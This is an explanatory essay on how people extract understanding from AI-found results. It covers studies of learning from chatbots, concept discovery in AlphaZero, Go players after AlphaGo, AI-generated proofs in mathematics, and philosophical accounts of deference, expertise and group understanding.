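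Contractor and Reyes's findings conflict with Melumad and Yun's less than they seem to. AI did not improve what people wrote in either study, and only Contractor and Reyes found a gain on tests of factual and conceptual knowledge. Their students also had to write an analytical essay while they learned. This may have made them work with the material instead of just reading it, but nobody has shown that it explains the difference.

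Reviews of many studies are mostly positive. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with better learning, though with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 participants and finds an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations. But the trials' results vary so much that the review's predicted range for a new trial runs from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and it rates the evidence as very uncertain. People can probably learn from a model's explanations, but it is much less safe to assume that a particular person has.

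How engaged learners feel is not a reliable guide to how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported becoming more engaged but scored lower than students who used traditional methods.

### Testing yourself

Readers can check their understanding by using it, most simply by putting the explanation away and explaining the matter in their own words. Rozenblit and Keil's work is good evidence that this exposes false confidence. Writing also exposed false confidence in the Redwood post's author, who had an AI system run the experiments and then spent 22 to 24 of the project's 28 hours on the write-up. The author suspects that automating the work may have slowed it down, "because I understood things more poorly".

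Noticing a gap in your understanding doesn't fill it, though. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, people who filled in blanks in a study guide written by ChatGPT became less overconfident than people who reread the text. They did better on questions that matched the blanks, but the study guides did not improve overall test scores.

Explaining something from memory also can't reveal that the original explanation was false, because someone could fluently repeat that velocity is conserved in collisions. Predicting what happens in a changed case is a better test. Suppose the carts bounce apart instead of sticking. A reader who believed GPT-3.5 would expect them to have the same velocity again, but if the collision loses no energy, the heavier cart moves off at 2 metres per second and the lighter one at 6. Chromik and colleagues' results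 suggest that this kind of test catches people who only feel that they understand. The reader needs an independent way to check the prediction, such as an experiment or a worked solution from another source, because the model that gave the bad explanation may also give a bad prediction.

A reader can also ask a colleague or another model to change one step of a correct explanation, and then try to find the change. This helps with proofs and programs, where a changed case can be hard to construct. The evidence for this method is more indirect. Wen and colleagues showed that readers can miss errors in convincing text, but did not show that practising on planted errors improves understanding. Finding one error also only shows that the reader understood that step, and they may not follow later steps in a long proof.

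## How do people get usable ideas out of a result a machine found first?

A machine can find something important and leave no explanation, or one so badly written that it hardly helps. People then have to work out the ideas themselves. Chess and Go players have had years of practice at this, because the best programs beat every human player without explaining their moves.

### Finding chess concepts inside AlphaZero

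AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's neural network for ideas that human players don't have. They then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

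The network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one list for each of its layers. The researchers concentrated on two layers, including layer 19, whose list has 16,384 numbers. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, defined by a weight for each number, with most weights set to zero. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position. The network may store some concepts in a more complicated way, and this method would miss those.

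The researchers used AlphaZero's choices to find concepts that nobody had named. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers took the chosen line of play and a worse one, and had a computer find the simplest set of weights that scored the chosen line higher at every step.

Suppose only three numbers described each position. The chosen line runs through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and the rejected line through (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line scores of 5 and 6, and the rejected line 3 and 4. So whatever the second number measures may be the reason for the choice. Sometimes a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and then the rejected line should score higher.

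This produces many candidates, and most are useless or already familiar. The researchers tried to avoid familiar ones from the start by using positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, so the disagreements pointed to things the program had learned late in its training.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

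Finally, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is probably rare in grandmasters' play, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

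Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred play in the same puzzles before solving new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
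| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen (usually valued at nine points) for a knight and a bishop (six points together). The sacrifice leaves White better if Black has pushed the pawn, because Black's king is then exposed, but it loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

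That is a real explanation because it identifies what would change the verdict, but it covers only one position. Other puzzles for the same concept look quite different, and Schut and colleagues admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be clear. They loosely describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces, and warn that this description may not capture it fully. So the grandmasters could apply the idea to new cases, which is one of the abilities that make up understanding, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the idea was.

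It is also uncertain whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and point out that looking at AlphaZero's moves may have just encouraged the grandmasters to search for stranger moves. The study could have tested this with a control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network did, but it had none. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn and discusses the possibility that players did worse on some puzzles because they were overthinking.

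The statistics are also weaker than they look. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Yet the grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, any results that fit this pattern and average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone is not a very good explanation, but a study with four people and four puzzles per concept can't show much more.

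### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go gives a much larger sample. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 players could train with superhuman programs of their own. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all.

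They had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose a move in every position and compared it with the player's. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's would give 52%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100. By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move that departed from every recorded game was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

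They could have done all this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorised the answer. Moves 21 to 50 had improved as well.
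- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. Those had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that copying those moves no longer counted as novelty. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests are strong evidence against pure memorisation of whole sequences, but weaker evidence about whether players learned reasons. A student can memorise that a certain shape works in a corner and play it in thousands of games that are new everywhere else on the board. The student's moves would improve on all four tests, even if they had no idea why the shape works. KataGo also graded the moves, so a player who picked up its habits would score well even on moves that weren't its first choice.

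Other evidence supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews a natural experiment in which Korean players had no access to the new software while they served in the army. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The review also reports that the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

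Over a longer period, the change looks smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mostly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than it had before AlphaGo, and players adopted no new families of openings. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen transformed the opening without any machine. The two studies are compatible, because players can find many new continuations within an old family. Beheim also points out that programs trained without human games came to favour many openings people already used, so players may have had less to learn about openings than they expected.

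Accounts from 2026 describe Go players often copying AI moves. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, players train to reproduce the program's moves "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them". In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), Ashe Vazquez Nuñez gives a first-hand account of students at a Go school who rely on AI moves. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that human play has matched the programs' choices much more closely since 2017.

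Close agreement is poor evidence of copying on its own, though, because a strong player and a strong program will often choose the same move simply because it is good. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. About 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's, and most of the years they covered came before AlphaGo, but the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

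Go players also copied verdicts from other players long before they could copy them from programs. Beheim describes a reply that was increasingly popular in the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen, by then a revered player, singled it out as poor, and professionals stopped playing it. Players could at least ask him why. With a program, they can try a different move and see how it responds, which is slower but can still lead to a reason. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of exchange to future lessons, so that a grandmaster could play the move they preferred and find out what was wrong with it.

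### Coining words for new concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts in ordinary language. Ordinary words already have meanings, so any description that uses them makes a new idea sound like old ones. The researchers suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who was also one of the chess researchers, argued more generally in 2025 that people and language models need new words for concepts that one side has and the other lacks. A developer can add a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. After seeing enough examples, the model responds to the word as intended. The researchers used this method to make words that controlled the length and variety of a model's answers.

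These experiments show that a new word can give a person more precise control over a model. But people already know what a long answer is, so the experiments don't show that a new word can teach a person a new idea from the model, which is harder. If someone called the chess concept from the bishop puzzle "glimming", a player would learn nothing from the word. They would still need the puzzles, and some way to test whether they and the program used the word for the same concept. The word would help later, when two players who had done the puzzles wanted to discuss them.

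Mathematicians routinely name an idea, define it exactly and then use the name thousands of times. A proof also gives them more to work with than a chess move does, because it contains every step, even if the steps are badly arranged.

### Three mathematical results of 2026

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős problem 1196, which goes back to Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, concerns the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of a primitive set, where log is the natural logarithm. The question is whether this sum is at most 1, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. The number theorist Jared Lichtman had shown that the sum is at most about 1.4.

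In April an amateur, Liam Price, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof. Lichtman said the raw text was poor and an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument. He and Terence Tao then shortened the proof, and its central idea turned out to be simple enough to explain with the number 12.

Imagine a random walk that starts at a number and keeps moving to smaller ones by dividing. From 12, it can divide by 2, by 4 or by 3. Choose each of these with a probability equal to the logarithm of the prime involved, divided by the logarithm of 12:

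- divide by 2 and move to 6, with probability log 2 / log 12, or about 28%;
- divide by 4 and move to 3, also with probability log 2 / log 12, since the prime involved is again 2;
- divide by 3 and move to 4, with probability log 3 / log 12, or about 44%.

The probabilities add up to 1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. The same rule works for every whole number above 1.

Every number the walk reaches divides all the earlier ones. So the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and its chances of visiting each member can't add up to more than 1. If the walk starts from a suitably random enormous number, its chance of visiting a particular large number *n* is about 1/(*n* log *n*). The total in the problem is therefore roughly the chance that the walk visits any member of the set, so it can't be much more than 1.

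This is about as good an outcome as one could hope for. The model gave a correct argument in bad prose, experts found the idea in it, and a reader can now see where the odd-looking expression 1/(*a* log *a*) comes from. Lichtman, Tao and several colleagues have since applied the walk to related problems about primitive sets.

The next example needed more advanced mathematics. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give many such pairs. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance exactly 1. Four of them lie along the grid lines, and the other eight come from the fact that 3² + 4² = 5², for example three steps across and four up. With a spacing of 1/65, each such point has 36. But the grid then needs 169 times as many points to cover the same area, and the number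 needed keeps growing as the spacing shrinks further. As a result, the number of unit distances exceeds *n* by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

In May an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. It found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ greater than 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. The points of a square grid represent a number system, the combinations *a* + *bi* with whole numbers *a* and *b*. The model used number systems with many more dimensions and projected them onto the plane. Some numbers in these systems have size exactly 1 by every relevant measure. Adding one of them moves a point exactly one unit in the plane without moving it far in the other dimensions. With a well-chosen family of systems, the number of such steps grows fast enough to disprove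 the conjecture.

Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The model hadn't given a value for δ, and Will Sawin worked out that 0.014 is possible. The proof uses number theory that is decades old, but few people who study arrangements of points would have thought to use it. So the usable idea is mostly the connection between the two fields, and geometers can now look for other problems where a high-dimensional number system beats a grid.

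The third result is a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers). The ordinary way takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and Maier reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the result.

An algorithm is unusual among results because people can, in principle, use it without understanding it. But exponents describe what happens for extremely large matrices, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size anyone needs. Somebody has to understand how the method saves steps to find out whether part of it helps with smaller matrices or a different problem. The outside researchers' proof is a good place to start, because they had to rebuild the argument instead of only checking it. In November OpenAI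 also proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, so they now want to know why the limit is 9/4.

In all three cases people had a correct result, experts who wanted to study it, and a way to express the main idea in terms that some specialists already knew. The attempts to shorten and explain the Riemann proof suggest that this work becomes much slower when the argument draws on many fields. Famous problems also attract volunteers, but if a model settles hundreds of obscure questions, there may be nobody willing to spend a month on each answer.

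### Who gets credit for the explanation

Digestion is the work of turning a correct result into ideas that people can explain, teach and reuse. In a 2026 lecture, Tao argued that mathematicians should reward this work more than being first to a proof.

At present, prizes mostly reward finding a proof first rather than making sense of it. This used to matter less, because the person who found a proof usually came to understand it along the way, and the prize rewarded both. When a model can produce the proof from a single prompt, the same prize rewards much less understanding, and the person who then spends three months making sense of the proof comes second.

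Even without AI, claiming a result before writing out a proof can discourage others from working on it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says he thought of his best theorem on the morning of a conference talk and added it as a remark at the bottom of his last slide. He had already left academia to start a company and expected to be too busy to write out a proof, so he hoped a younger mathematician would do it. He now thinks this was stupid. Because he had claimed the result, others had little reason to do the work. A company that releases hundreds of AI-generated theorems could discourage such work across a whole field.

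The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a related argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. Programmers say they take on technical debt when they use a quick, messy solution that saves time now but creates more work later. An unexplained proof can create the same kind of debt, because one person announces the answer and leaves everyone else to make it usable.

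Cohn calls this unfair because people misunderstand what open problems are for. Mathematicians publish lists of them to suggest where others might look for something interesting. Whoever solves one benefits from that guidance, and in exchange helps the community understand the solution and poses new problems. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and was glad because her solution opened up work that others, including Cohn, could do. Someone who posts an impenetrable solution uses the guidance but gives little back, and may even leave the field worse off if others lose interest in a question that now looks finished.

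Cohn grants that AI solutions can be correct and contain important new ideas. But the models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and they often produce what Cohn calls "math slop", full of unnecessary complications and long, unmotivated calculations. Reading it carefully can be miserable, and people get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when they understand it better than the discoverer. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

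Cohn goes further and says that writing down an impenetrable solution is barely progress. Cohn compares it to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which the wider community has never understood and which has had little impact. But mathematicians also can't agree that Mochizuki's proof is correct, and a proof that Lean has accepted doesn't have that problem. The Riemann proof let people drop the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption from hundreds of theorems before anybody could explain the proof. That is very useful, even though people still had to work out an explanation. Cohn's argument is more convincing for results that nobody needs as a step towards something else, where people mostly wanted the insight.

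Cohn also doubts that people can use answers for long without understanding them. People who lack that understanding tend to ask the wrong question, so a bare answer won't give them what they need. The unit-distance problem is a fairly good example. Hardly anyone needs to know how many pairs of points can lie one unit apart, and someone given only the number 1.014 would have no reason to look at number theory.

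Rewarding people for digesting a result would not be simple. A committee can check who proved a theorem first and have a computer verify the proof, but it has no such test for whether an exposition has helped anyone. Clear writing is an unreliable guide, since a model can write clearly and a reader can enjoy a smooth account without learning much from it. A better sign is that other people use the idea for something new, as they did with the random walk on the integers. That takes time, though, and young mathematicians usually need a job sooner.

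The low prestige of exposition is also an obstacle. Bessis quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds". In Bessis's half-joking summary of the profession's rules, definitions are worth nothing, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

### What theorems are for

Bessis thinks those rules get the value of mathematics backwards, and again uses his own career as evidence. In a paper he never submitted to a journal, he worked out a more general framework for a subfield called Garside theory. The paper's main theorem was easy to prove, but it was hard to sense that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and to find definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians have cited the paper dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language.

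He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. He calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

Bessis calls the formal system of axioms and theorems *official math*, and the intuitions people use to navigate it *secret math*. Mathematicians want the understanding that used to come with theorems, but they judge each other by the theorems themselves because those are public and easy to count. Bessis worries that the public thinks mathematics consists of producing theorems, and will therefore conclude that machines have finished it.

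Bessis may be right about most of this, but he arguably undersells theorems. He could tell that his definition was good partly because it helped prove a conjecture people already cared about. Anybody can write down definitions, but it is difficult to tell the deep ones from the merely elegant without hard theorems to test them on. Machines that prove theorems could help with this, because a mathematician could find out in an afternoon what follows from a new definition.

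Machines may also learn to make good definitions. In the AlphaZero experiment, researchers looked for something similar, a unit of knowledge that helps with many different positions. They could discard nearly all the candidates automatically, but those that remained had no name or clear description, so people had to supply both.

### If machines find everything first

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a possible future in which superintelligent AI has written a library containing every possible proof. Mathematicians could read anything in it but could never add a new proof. Litt thinks they "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", and that his own job wouldn't change, because it already consists of trying to understand things.

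The library would also need a very good catalogue, because nearly all of its theorems would interest no one, such as the fact that 48,217 + 9,306 = 57,523. Someone would have to decide what to look up. They could ask an AI for the important theorems, but they would have to say who the theorems should be important to, and for what. They would need some understanding of mathematics already to do that, which supports Cohn's point about asking the right question.

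Mathematicians in early 2026 had nothing like Litt's library, which contains only correct proofs. The article reports on First Proof, the test that OpenAI's ten research problems came from. OpenAI's model seems to have got five right and Google DeepMind's about six, and together they solved perhaps eight. Litt was impressed, but added that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage, with some mistakes buried deep in tedious calculations. Formal proof has since made it much easier to reject the incorrect proofs, but it doesn't make the correct ones pleasant to read.

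Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which Nature published in 2000, describes a similar future much more gloomily. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. Enhanced people called metahumans have taken science beyond what ordinary humans can follow, and the journal has not received a report of original research for 25 years. Some human scientists have quit. Others interpret metahuman work, which the story calls hermeneutics. They study cryptic translations of metahuman papers or take apart metahuman devices to see how they work.

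Critics in the story consider interpretation a waste of time, like working out how to smelt bronze when you can already get steel tools. The editor replies that humans aren't competing with metahumans, and that people who interpret the results may still find uses the metahumans overlooked or never cared about.

Litt and Chiang describe nearly the same job, but Litt's version sounds much better, partly because his readers can understand what they read if they work at it, while Chiang's scientists get fragments. Mathematicians in 2026 have had both experiences. A student can learn the idea behind Erdős problem 1196 in an afternoon. The grandmasters, after studying their puzzles, found the machine's move a little less than half the time.

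People also differ in what they hoped to get from the work. Litt wants to understand mathematics and doesn't much mind who finds a result first. A scientist who wants to discover something nobody has known would find the library a sad place, however good its books, and paying people more to digest them would only partly make up for that.

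## Whose understanding is enough: the user's, an expert's, the community's or the machine's?

Understanding a hard result can take months, so most people who rely on one will never do it. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether 2^89 − 1 is prime. A standard test runs a short calculation on the number once for each whole number from 2 to 7,611. If the number passes every time, it is prime, provided the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The programmer is relying on a proof they can't follow. They could try to learn it, leave it to a number theorist, assume that number theorists understand it between them, or leave it to Claude.

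### The person who uses the answer

The best argument for asking users to understand is that people should think for themselves, which Immanuel Kant made one of his rules for avoiding error. In Hardwig's account of its appeal, people who give up their own judgement can't be sure whether others are informing or misinforming them. Some mathematicians also want to understand a proof for themselves. The number theorist Michael Harris recalls in Boston Review that Frank Bonsall, reacting to the four-colour theorem, called "our own personal understanding" the essential element of a proof. Bonsall thought nobody could have it if a computer did part of the argument out of sight.

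Understanding also protects people from misusing a result. The limit of 7,611 is twice the square of the number's natural logarithm, so a number with twice as many digits needs a limit about four times as high. A programmer who kept using 7,611 for the larger number would lose the guarantee and get no warning. They can avoid this mistake by understanding what the theorem says, which takes minutes, without knowing why it is true.

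Nobody could meet the stronger demand for everything they believe. Someone who did nothing but study for 2,000 hours a year, at 100 hours per subject, would cover 800 subjects in forty years, and 100 hours would not bring most people close to understanding the Riemann proof. Hardwig calls thinking for yourself about everything a "romantic ideal" and argues that anyone who tried it would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a tension between autonomy and the love of truth. For nearly any question, somebody else is better placed to find the answer, so a person who mainly wants the truth should usually ask them.

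People can still pick a few subjects to think through, which can help others even if it doesn't improve the thinker's own beliefs. Suppose three people are each right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the vote is right only 70% of the time, even though each person is as accurate as before.

### An expert

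Hardwig's alternative is to rely on someone who does understand, which Hardwig thinks is often more rational than thinking for yourself, even when you disagree with the expert. A patient can object to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can tell whether the objection is any good. The patient may have to accept that the objection is bad even though it still seems good to them. Hardwig also says that patients should not diagnose themselves after reading a little about their condition.

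Laypeople have one way to resist an expert, which is to argue that the expert has something to gain, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Experts have less need of such objections among themselves because they can test each other's arguments directly.

The main difficulty is finding the right expert. People who don't know what doctors know can spot only the obvious quacks. They can ask other doctors, but then they are relying on more experts. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on some other basis.

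People who defer can also end up understanding very little of what they accept. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling a listener that a quark is a fundamental particle, when the listener knows neither term. The listener can check the physicist's credentials and have excellent grounds for believing the sentence, but can hardly do anything with it.

An expert's understanding would be enough for the programmer, who needs only the guarantee and perhaps someone to ask whether it covers a new case. But by 20 November 2026, no expert had mastered the whole Riemann proof.

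### When the chain of trust ends in a system

Scientists used instruments they couldn't explain long before AI, and Koskinen describes how philosophers made sense of this. A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument trusts the people who designed it, just as people crossing a bridge trust the engineers who built it. Trust differs from mere reliance on an object, such as the bridge itself, because only a person can betray you. As long as somebody understood the instrument and could answer for it, the chain of trust ended with a person.

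Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement, because the designers don't fully understand their systems either. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a small, psychedelic-looking patch to confuse image classifiers. When they photographed a scene containing the patch, the classifiers labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. The reason was not entirely clear. Before anyone found this weakness, a scientist could not have learned about it by asking the people who built the classifier.

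Ortmann's reply in *Of opaque oracles*, that tested reliability is enough, works well when the system only has to be right. But Hardwig's experts both vouch for a claim and deal with objections and questions that other people can't judge. A proof checker is better than any human expert at vouching for a claim, but it can't deal with those objections and questions, since its acceptance of Alpöge's code doesn't show whether the method would work for other functions.

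A language model can answer that kind of question, which makes it more like an expert than a telescope, but it can be hard to know whether to believe the answer. When Nielsen argued that trivially true conditions made the Riemann proof invalid, readers who understood proof checking could see for themselves why he was wrong. Someone who had to ask a model and couldn't judge its reply would have been relying on the model's track record again.

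### The community

Sometimes no one person understands a whole result, even when people did all the work. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved the "charmed" particles it was looking for. Building and improving the equipment took about fifty person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps fifty more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

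Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. Perhaps individuals can know things without having the evidence, or even without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps the community is the knower, and its members are entitled to say only "we know". Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that some mathematics papers have twenty authors who each understand their own part, that nobody understands the whole, and that this is fine.

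The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills well over ten thousand pages in several hundred articles. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that it was finished. But one part, about "quasithin" groups, existed only as a long, incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that part, more than 1,200 pages long, in 2004. For about twenty years, many mathematicians had relied on a step that nobody had completed. They could complete it because some of them still understood that part of the subject.

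Boyd (2019) argues in *Group Understanding* that a group can fail to understand something even when every member understands it. In one example, two historians each know a real cause of the fall of Rome. One blames invading tribes and the other blames corruption, and either would have been enough to bring the empire down. Each historian understands the fall to some degree, but they reject each other's explanations, so as a pair they can't give a consistent account of it.

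Boyd also points out that adding up members' beliefs can give contradictory results. Suppose a car makes a noise because its brakes are worn and its wheels are out of line. One mechanic has noticed only the brakes, a second only the wheels, and a third both. In a vote, they would accept each fault separately by two to one but reject the full explanation by the same margin.

In Boyd's own view, a group can grasp an explanation together, much as friends can pull a drowning man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. This can happen if the claim and the reasons for it are somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another. They also have to know that they share a goal and couldn't reach it alone. Specialists in a garage who trust and talk to each other could work out what causes a noise in a car, but if they work in isolation, they may fix the car without anyone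 learning what was wrong.

This reliance has to be mutual. If one of the friends is a bodybuilder who could do the rescue alone, and the others hold the rope only to look helpful, the bodybuilder, not the group, has a grip on it. A research team that adds nothing to a finished proof from a language model is in much the same position as the bodybuilder's friends. By Boyd's standard, the team would not understand the proof, even if its members cooperated well on everything else.

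Mutual reliance can also hide a gap in understanding, because everyone assumes that somebody else has the missing piece. This could happen in the quasithin groups. Boyd leaves open how a group has to store its reasons, so a document that nobody has read might count. A group could then meet the condition even if none of its members grasped the part that mattered.

Criticism is the usual protection against this. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus can count as knowledge:

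1. It has recognised public places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. (A beginner's opinion does not have to count as much as a specialist's on every question.)

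The Riemann proof largely met these conditions within days on the question of correctness. Anyone could object in public, and critics could appeal to Lean as a standard. But hardly anyone could criticise the ideas. To argue that a step is needlessly roundabout, you have to know what the step is for. Longino also wants critics with different points of view, so that no assumption survives just because everybody shares it. Those differences become harder to maintain if mathematicians all take their questions to the same few models.

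### The machine

Perhaps Claude understood the Riemann proof when no person did. Hills's list of abilities doesn't include having a brain, so a system with every ability on it would seem to understand. Boyd gives three reasons for thinking that groups can understand: people naturally talk about groups that way, attributing understanding to them helps explain how they manage difficult tasks, and outsiders consult them as experts. All three also apply to language models in 2026. Anyone who accepts that a garage can understand cars therefore needs a further reason to deny that Claude can understand a proof.

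Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model's answer as a random walk through a network of words and word fragments, where each step depends on how likely a piece of text is to follow what came before, and the conclusion is just where the walk stops. They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, and that a bigger model only estimates the likelihoods better. They also say that a model given a transcript could classify the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, because the transcript doesn't convey the speaker's tone.

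The fact that models produce text piece by piece doesn't settle what they can do. One could accurately describe a mathematician as a mass of cells passing signals to each other, but nobody could tell from that description whether the mathematician understood Galois theory. Models have also helped produce 17 million lines of code that a proof checker accepts, and a system that tracked only what sounds plausible would have had little chance of doing that.

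A better reason for doubt is that a system can have some of the abilities without the others. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer about the colliding carts but explained it wrongly. AlphaZero found excellent chess moves and couldn't explain any of them. Finding a result is therefore weak evidence that a system can explain it, and people have to test the two abilities separately. The evidence from the Riemann proof is mixed. Claude proposed the decisive chain of theta lifts and helped Liu with a written proof, but its own attempt to write out the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

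Harris notes that philosophers define mathematical understanding differently. Depending on the definition, AI may understand mathematics as people do, understand it in some alien way, or have no need to understand it. Harris thinks mathematical understanding has to be something people can share, and that sharing it depends on a common culture. Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Harris that mathematicians care about their reputations, which gives readers some reason to assume good faith, and that machines have no such concern. Proof checkers can catch a machine's wrong proofs, but they don't supply that common culture.

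Suppose that Claude understood a proof of the Riemann hypothesis perfectly, but that nobody could follow its explanation without thirty years of study. The mathematicians who had wanted to know why the hypothesis is true would still not understand why. They could benefit somewhat from Claude's understanding, for example by asking it to extend the method and checking the results in Lean. But they would be in roughly the position of the grandmasters who learned to find AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain the idea behind them.

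### A test for handing over research

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that human understanding is the kind that science needs. They begin by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They think people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on the oracle could not explain why its vaccines worked, or carry on if the oracle were gone. They also assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will still hold when models improve.

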